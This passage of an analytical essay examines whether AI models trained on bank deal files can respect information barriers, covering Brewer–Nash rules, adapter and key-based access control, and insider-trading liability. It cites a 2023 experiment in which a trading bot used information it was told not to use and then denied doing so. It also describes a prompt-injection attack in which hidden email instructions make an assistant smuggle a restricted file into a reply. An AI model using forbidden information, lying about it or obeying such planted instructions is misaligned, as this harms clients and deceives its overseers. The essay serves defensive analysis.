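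number of leak cases ≈ N × r × (chance of detection) × (chance of charges once detected)

If regulators had brought ten leak cases over a period in which banks held 100,000 secrets, the leakage rate would depend on the share of leaks that led to charges. The rate would be 0.02% if half of all leaks did, and 1% if only one in 100 did. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because undetected leaks don't appear in any record.

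The cases also differ in kind. In a count of barrier failures, the SEC's action against Virtu, which may have involved no leak, would count equally with the Morgan Stanley case, which covered more than three years of disclosures. Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. If the SEC doubled its chance of catching a leak, and this deterred half of the would-be leakers, the number of cases would stay the same while the number of leaks fell by half.

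## Whether a model can have an information barrier

A bank's information barrier depends on most employees never seeing the Alder memo. If the bank trained one model on all its deal files and let everyone use it, traders still couldn't open the memo, but they could question a model trained on it. Computer scientists formally defined the bank's rule in 1989, so we can check whether such a model would break the rule.

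### The Brewer–Nash rules

Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, sort a firm's files by company and then group competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". The computer system records who has read what. A person may open a file only if it meets one of two conditions:

- it concerns a company whose files that person has already read;
- it concerns a company in a class from which that person has read nothing.

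Suppose the bank advises five rival carmakers. A new analyst can start with any of them, but after reading one carmaker's files, the analyst is not allowed to read the other four's. The analyst can still read one oil company's files, because oil companies are in a different class. The bank needs at least five analysts to cover all five carmakers.

Brewer and Nash's second rule lets people write to a company's files only if they can't read confidential information about any other company. Without this rule, an analyst who works on carmaker A and the oil company could copy A's plans into the oil company's folder, where a colleague who works on carmaker B and the same oil company could read them. Brewer and Nash prove that, with the rule in place, confidential information never leaves its own company's files.

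In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) objected that the very strict writing rule lets each person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. Kessler proposed a version with more walls and freer writing. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) add that the original model left the meaning of write access unclear, and that people can lose that access after gaining it.

### A model that has read both sides

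Brewer and Nash apply their rules to people and to any program that acts for them. A model trained on all five carmakers' files has processed data from both sides of every information barrier between them before anyone asks it a question.

The writing rule also leads to this result. Training reads files and writes to the weights. If the weights may hold carmaker A's secrets, they belong with A's files, so the training program must not also read B's. It must not read the oil company's files either, because the writing rule covers every other company, not just competitors.

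Under either rule, five competing clients need at least five separately trained models or adapters. But with three clients in each of three industries, the reading rule alone would allow three models, each trained on data from one client per industry, while the writing rule would require nine.

The bank can't make an analyst forget a file, but it can keep a clean copy of a general model and start from that copy for each client. A model that sees client files only at run time can begin every session with an empty history. The bank would still have to track each person using the model, who could otherwise ask about carmaker A in one session and carmaker B in the next. It would also have to treat anything an assistant saves to memory as writing.

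### What counts as sanitized

Brewer and Nash exempt "sanitized" information, which anyone may read. A company's information is sanitized when it is disguised so that nobody can discover which company it came from. They note that this works only if there is enough data to prevent people from working out the source. They assume that it can be done, citing Brewer's earlier work on commercial practice.

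Five carmakers may be too few for an average to hide each one's plans. If the bank tells its clients that they plan to spend an average of $2 billion each on batteries, anyone who knows four of the plans can calculate the fifth. If the bank has only two clients in the industry, one that intends to spend $1 billion would know that the other intends to spend $3 billion.

An AI vendor could plausibly argue that training sanitizes a memo that appeared once in pretraining, because the weights mix small adjustments from thousands of documents. The argument is much less plausible for a fine-tuned model. Even if nobody could recover a sentence from the model, it might have learned one client's method, which can also be a secret. Differential privacy could provide a measurable standard if the bank treated each client's files as a single record, but with five clients the model would learn almost nothing.

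### Clearance for every training file

The simplest way to apply a barrier to weights is to restrict who may use them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users should be allowed to use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. Under this rule, nobody has to work out what the model memorized. If the bank's permissions already follow Brewer and Nash, no one may read two carmakers' files, so no one could use a model trained on both.

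If every user of a model must be allowed to read all its training data, serving more users can mean leaving out useful data. Suppose 20,000 employees may read 9,000 general documents, and ten bankers may also read 1,000 files on the Alder deal. The bank can train a model on the 9,000 documents for everyone, or on all 10,000 for only the ten bankers.

If an administrator doesn't specify a group, the method looks for the combination of people and documents with the most permitted pairs. Counting each employee separately gives the general model 180 million pairs and the deal team's model 100,000, so the method would choose the general model, which has learned nothing about the deal. An administrator can avoid this by naming the deal team first. The software then selects every document that the whole team may read.

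Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. They take each existing permission list, find all the documents that everyone on it is allowed to read, and add anyone else allowed to read all of those documents. Their employer, Microsoft, offers this in its Copilot Tuning product. Bhatt and colleagues consider output filters inadequate because a filter can detect a social security number but can't determine whether an answer came from a file the user isn't allowed to read.

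### Separate adapters and expert modules

The bank could instead keep one general model for everyone and train a separate set of weights on each client's data. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) trains one such set, called an adapter, for each "security domain", a group of records that require the same permission. When a request arrives, the system checks the user's permissions and turns on only the matching adapter, so weights trained on other domains do not affect the answer.

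They tested their implementation with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets. An auditor used membership inference to distinguish the active domain's training records from another domain's. With Llama, a simple loss-based test achieved an AUC (where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.97 on four datasets. On the fifth, whose domains were artificial divisions of similar medical texts, it scored 0.81, but a stronger test scored 1.00. These results show that the system activated the right adapter. The assurance that other clients' data stays out comes from the system's design and depends on correct permissions.

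Combining adapters worked badly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy for users with access to two domains was 0.59 higher with the right adapter than with the wrong one when a new adapter was trained on both domains. That difference fell to 0.20 when two separate adapters ran together and 0.18 when they were merged, mainly because authorized users got worse answers.

Training an adapter for every combination of domains soon becomes impractical, since ten domains have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. The Brewer–Nash reading rule would reduce that number. If the ten domains were clients in two industries of five competitors each, a user could have access to at most one client from each industry, which leaves 6 × 6 − 1 = 35 combinations. *AC-LoRA* describes a related system that picks adapters by the user's permissions and the adapters' similarity to the question.

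*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses larger modules and lets each owner train one without handing over any data. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several blocks of weights, called experts. Each owner trains an expert alongside a frozen public model, so that the experts work together when combined later. Removing an expert removes its owner's data from the model's answers, with no retraining.

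In a test with public text and three specialist datasets, the combined model averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same computation as the combined model, and 51.5 with about twice as much. So separation lowered performance somewhat, but much less than leaving out the specialist data did.

The experts can still leak training data to whoever holds them. The researchers tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents, with ten attempts at each. They recovered 0.1% from a public model not trained on the documents, 1.6% from a model trained on them, and 0.7% from the combined model. A bank that gave its expert to an outside host would therefore be protected from the host's other customers, but not fully from the host. The researchers recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

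The router may also reveal something about an owner's private documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) objects that FlexOlmo shares the average of the numerical representations of those documents. If an owner had only one document, the average would be that document's representation. The objection is somewhat overstated, because FlexOlmo only starts from this average and adjusts it during training, but an owner with few documents has reason to worry.

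Parts of a module may still run after the software has switched it off. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added private experts to an existing model and had the system check the user's permission before the router could choose any of them. The system treated missing or malformed permissions as a refusal. In 96 requests that the system should have denied, including attempts to impersonate privileged users, no private expert ran. When they put an ordinary adapter behind a similar check, parts of it still ran 1,225 times during denied requests, about 0.04% of the number for permitted ones. They did not show that this leaked anything.

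The private experts raised the score on one test of using software tools from 50.7% to 72.0%, but the score on another fell from 15.0% to 14.4%. Huang and Singh also caution that blocking an expert does not prove that the public model lacks the same ability. A trader without access to Alder's module might still get a good estimate of the bid from public accounts.

### Keys inside a shared model

A key can also control access to confidential information inside one set of weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained models in which a secret key rearranges about 5% of the weights. In one test, they taught a model facts about 400 invented people. The model recalled all 400 with the key and none without it.

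The developer has to plan for this from the start of pretraining, which takes about 5% more computation. The largest model tested had only 650 million weights. The method also extends to a hierarchy of access levels, but rival clients don't fit a hierarchy because neither should be able to see the other's data. A bank that runs its own model could more simply store each client's adapter separately.

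Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, put the key at the start of each request. A valid key activates an adapter that reveals private details, and any other request goes to an adapter trained to hide them. The system picked the right adapter every time in their tests. But a stolen key works until someone revokes it, and the method does not try to prevent misuse by authorized users. If the revealing adapter were trained on every client's files, one banker's key would give access to all of them.

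### Training a model to withhold

Other designs give one model access to everything and try to control what it reveals to each user. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues subtly alter each query according to the user's rights and train the model to release sensitive information only when it detects the right signal. In Brewer–Nash terms, such a model has already accessed both sides' information, and its training restricts only what it reveals.

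| Design | Could weights trained on the Alder memo affect a trader's answer? | What protection mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for every training file | No | Correct permissions |
| Separate adapter or expert | No, if it does not run | Correct permissions and routing |
| Key that rearranges shared weights | Yes, though tests recovered no private facts without the key | A secret key and successful training |
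| One model trained or steered to withhold | Yes | How the model responds to every possible question |

Some of these methods work well in ordinary use. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's internal calculations according to the user's permissions. In a test with medical records, 0.0% to 2.5% of answers leaked restricted information. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method against attackers who pretend to have another role. About 90% of attacks succeeded when the model had no access rules, around 30% when its instructions included them, and 8% to 10% with this method.

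Those rates are too high to protect information about a takeover bid. At 2.5% per question, a trader who asked 100 questions would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one leak, if the questions were independent. In practice they would not be fully independent, and the bank could limit them, but it could not honestly say that it had an information barrier.

Zhang and colleagues argue that dividing a model into parts is impractical because privileged knowledge is entangled with its general abilities. This is a strong objection to splitting a model already trained on everything, but a much weaker one when the bank starts with a general model and puts each client's data in a new module, as the experiments with adapters and experts did.

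Withholding can still be a useful second layer. A compliance officer, for example, may legitimately have two clients' files in one session but need a report for only one client. Sun and colleagues point out that ordinary permissions control what reaches the model but not how the model uses it.

A separate check also helps. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write database queries while obeying rules on who could see which tables and columns. On the harder of two datasets, checking each query in a second step raised GPT-4o-mini's score for correct refusals from 0.70 to 0.85. Longer and more complex rules made every system less reliable. The models tested are old, and current ones would probably do better, but a bank with thousands of deals has very long rules.

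### Retrieval filtered by permission

With retrieval, the bank can leave client files out of training. The search software checks permissions before it places a document in the context, so a trader can't retrieve the Alder memo.

Bhatt and colleagues show why checking only the permissions of the person who typed the request may not be enough. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email, the assistant may fetch a file that Alice can read but Bob can't. Bob may have hidden instructions in his email that make the assistant encode the file's contents in an innocent-looking reply. The attack can succeed even if a person reviews both messages. The researchers therefore propose that the software check the permissions of everyone in the exchange.

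They also argue that retrieval can't replace fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches a model a field more effectively and leaves it less text to process for each request. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, but the point is reasonable. A context of a million tokens holds about 500 memos, while fine-tuning can teach a model how the bank values companies from 10,000 memos.

However, much of that advantage comes from learning across clients, which the barrier forbids when their files are confidential. It is fairer to compare retrieval with an adapter trained on a single client's files. A deal team with 300 short documents could put them all in the model's context. The bank would lose more by giving up fine-tuning for a client with decades of records.

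### How far the comparison with bank staff goes

Several of the bank's existing controls carry over to models. The control room could approve training data the way it approves bringing an analyst over the wall, and record who may use the resulting adapter. Logs can show who asked what and which documents the model received. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, recommends separating data by deal, restricting both models and users, and keeping outputs where compliance staff can review them. It also warns against AI agents that put material from several deals into one shared store.

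Some controls work better on models than on people. The bank can ask a model the same question a thousand times with Alder's adapter on and off, and compare the answers. It can also delete the adapter when the deal ends, whereas a banker who leaves the team still remembers the price and may tell someone.

Other controls work less well for models. Investigators can ask an employee where an idea came from and check the answer against emails and phone records. A model's explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how it produced its answer. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a trading bot used information it had been instructed not to use, then denied having done so. They suggest that firms consider controls besides written instructions.

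The bank can also move an employee or bar one from a deal while everyone else keeps working. A shared model trained on data from both sides is like an executive above the wall, except that it advises thousands of people at once. Blocking it from answering questions about Birch could itself tip off traders, and withdrawing it would leave the whole bank without it.

Surveillance has a similar problem. If one trader buys 50,000 Birch shares before the bid, compliance can look for a link to the deal team. If a model makes 500 traders slightly more optimistic about Birch and each buys 100 extra shares, the total is the same, but no single purchase looks unusual. Compliance would have to look for patterns among everyone who used the model.

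### Trading on what a model learned

Suppose the bank trained its model on the Alder memo, and a trader who doesn't know about the memo buys Birch shares on the model's advice. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, an analysis by another law firm, asks whether the bank has then traded on inside information "even if no human ever directly reviewed the confidential data". It concludes that the bank may be liable, though the SEC has never brought such a case. Michael and colleagues also know of no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model.

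Insider trading generally requires someone to buy or sell securities on the basis of MNPI, in breach of a duty and with intent to deceive. Some US courts require proof that the trader used the information, while others require only that the trader knowingly possessed it. Neither test fits this trader easily. If the model merely moved Birch from 40th to third on a list of likely takeover targets, the trader possessed no recognizable secret, and proving use would mean showing that the memo changed the ranking. The case against the trader would be much stronger if the model's output had revealed that Alder would bid $42 and the trader had realized that this came from a confidential file.

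Michael and colleagues expect the SEC to look for intent among the people who work with the model. It could ask who approved the training data, whether they knew it contained material nonpublic information, and who checked the model's answers. An employee who knowingly gave a trading model confidential deal files could create liability for the firm, although an employee's knowledge is not automatically attributed to the firm.

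Gesmer also discusses a bolder theory, which no court has tested, that training on MNPI is itself a misuse of it. The firm points to the SEC's win against Matthew Panuwat, who learned that Pfizer would buy his employer and bought options in a similar company. By analogy, a model trained on the Alder memo might recommend one of Birch's competitors. But Panuwat knew about the deal himself, so his case does not settle what happens when only a model has processed the information.

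The bank can reply that analysts may lawfully combine public facts with immaterial nonpublic ones they are free to use (the mosaic theory), and that a model may do the same with far more data. It can also reply that old information is less likely to be material. These replies would help a bank that had screened its training data, but not one that included the memo while the bid was secret, because the price was material on its own.

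Liability for weak controls is the more immediate risk, because the SEC would not need to prove that anyone misused the memo. Michael and colleagues stress that controls must be reasonable, not perfect, and that the industry has not yet agreed what counts as reasonable for AI. A bank would have a good defense, even if something leaked, if it had kept live deals out of training, tested its model and logged its use, but a poor defense if it had trained on live deal files and opened the model to traders.

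The bank could limit training to finished deals whose bids have become public. It would still have to check each client's contract, because a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit, and some of the client's other information may still be secret after the bid is public.
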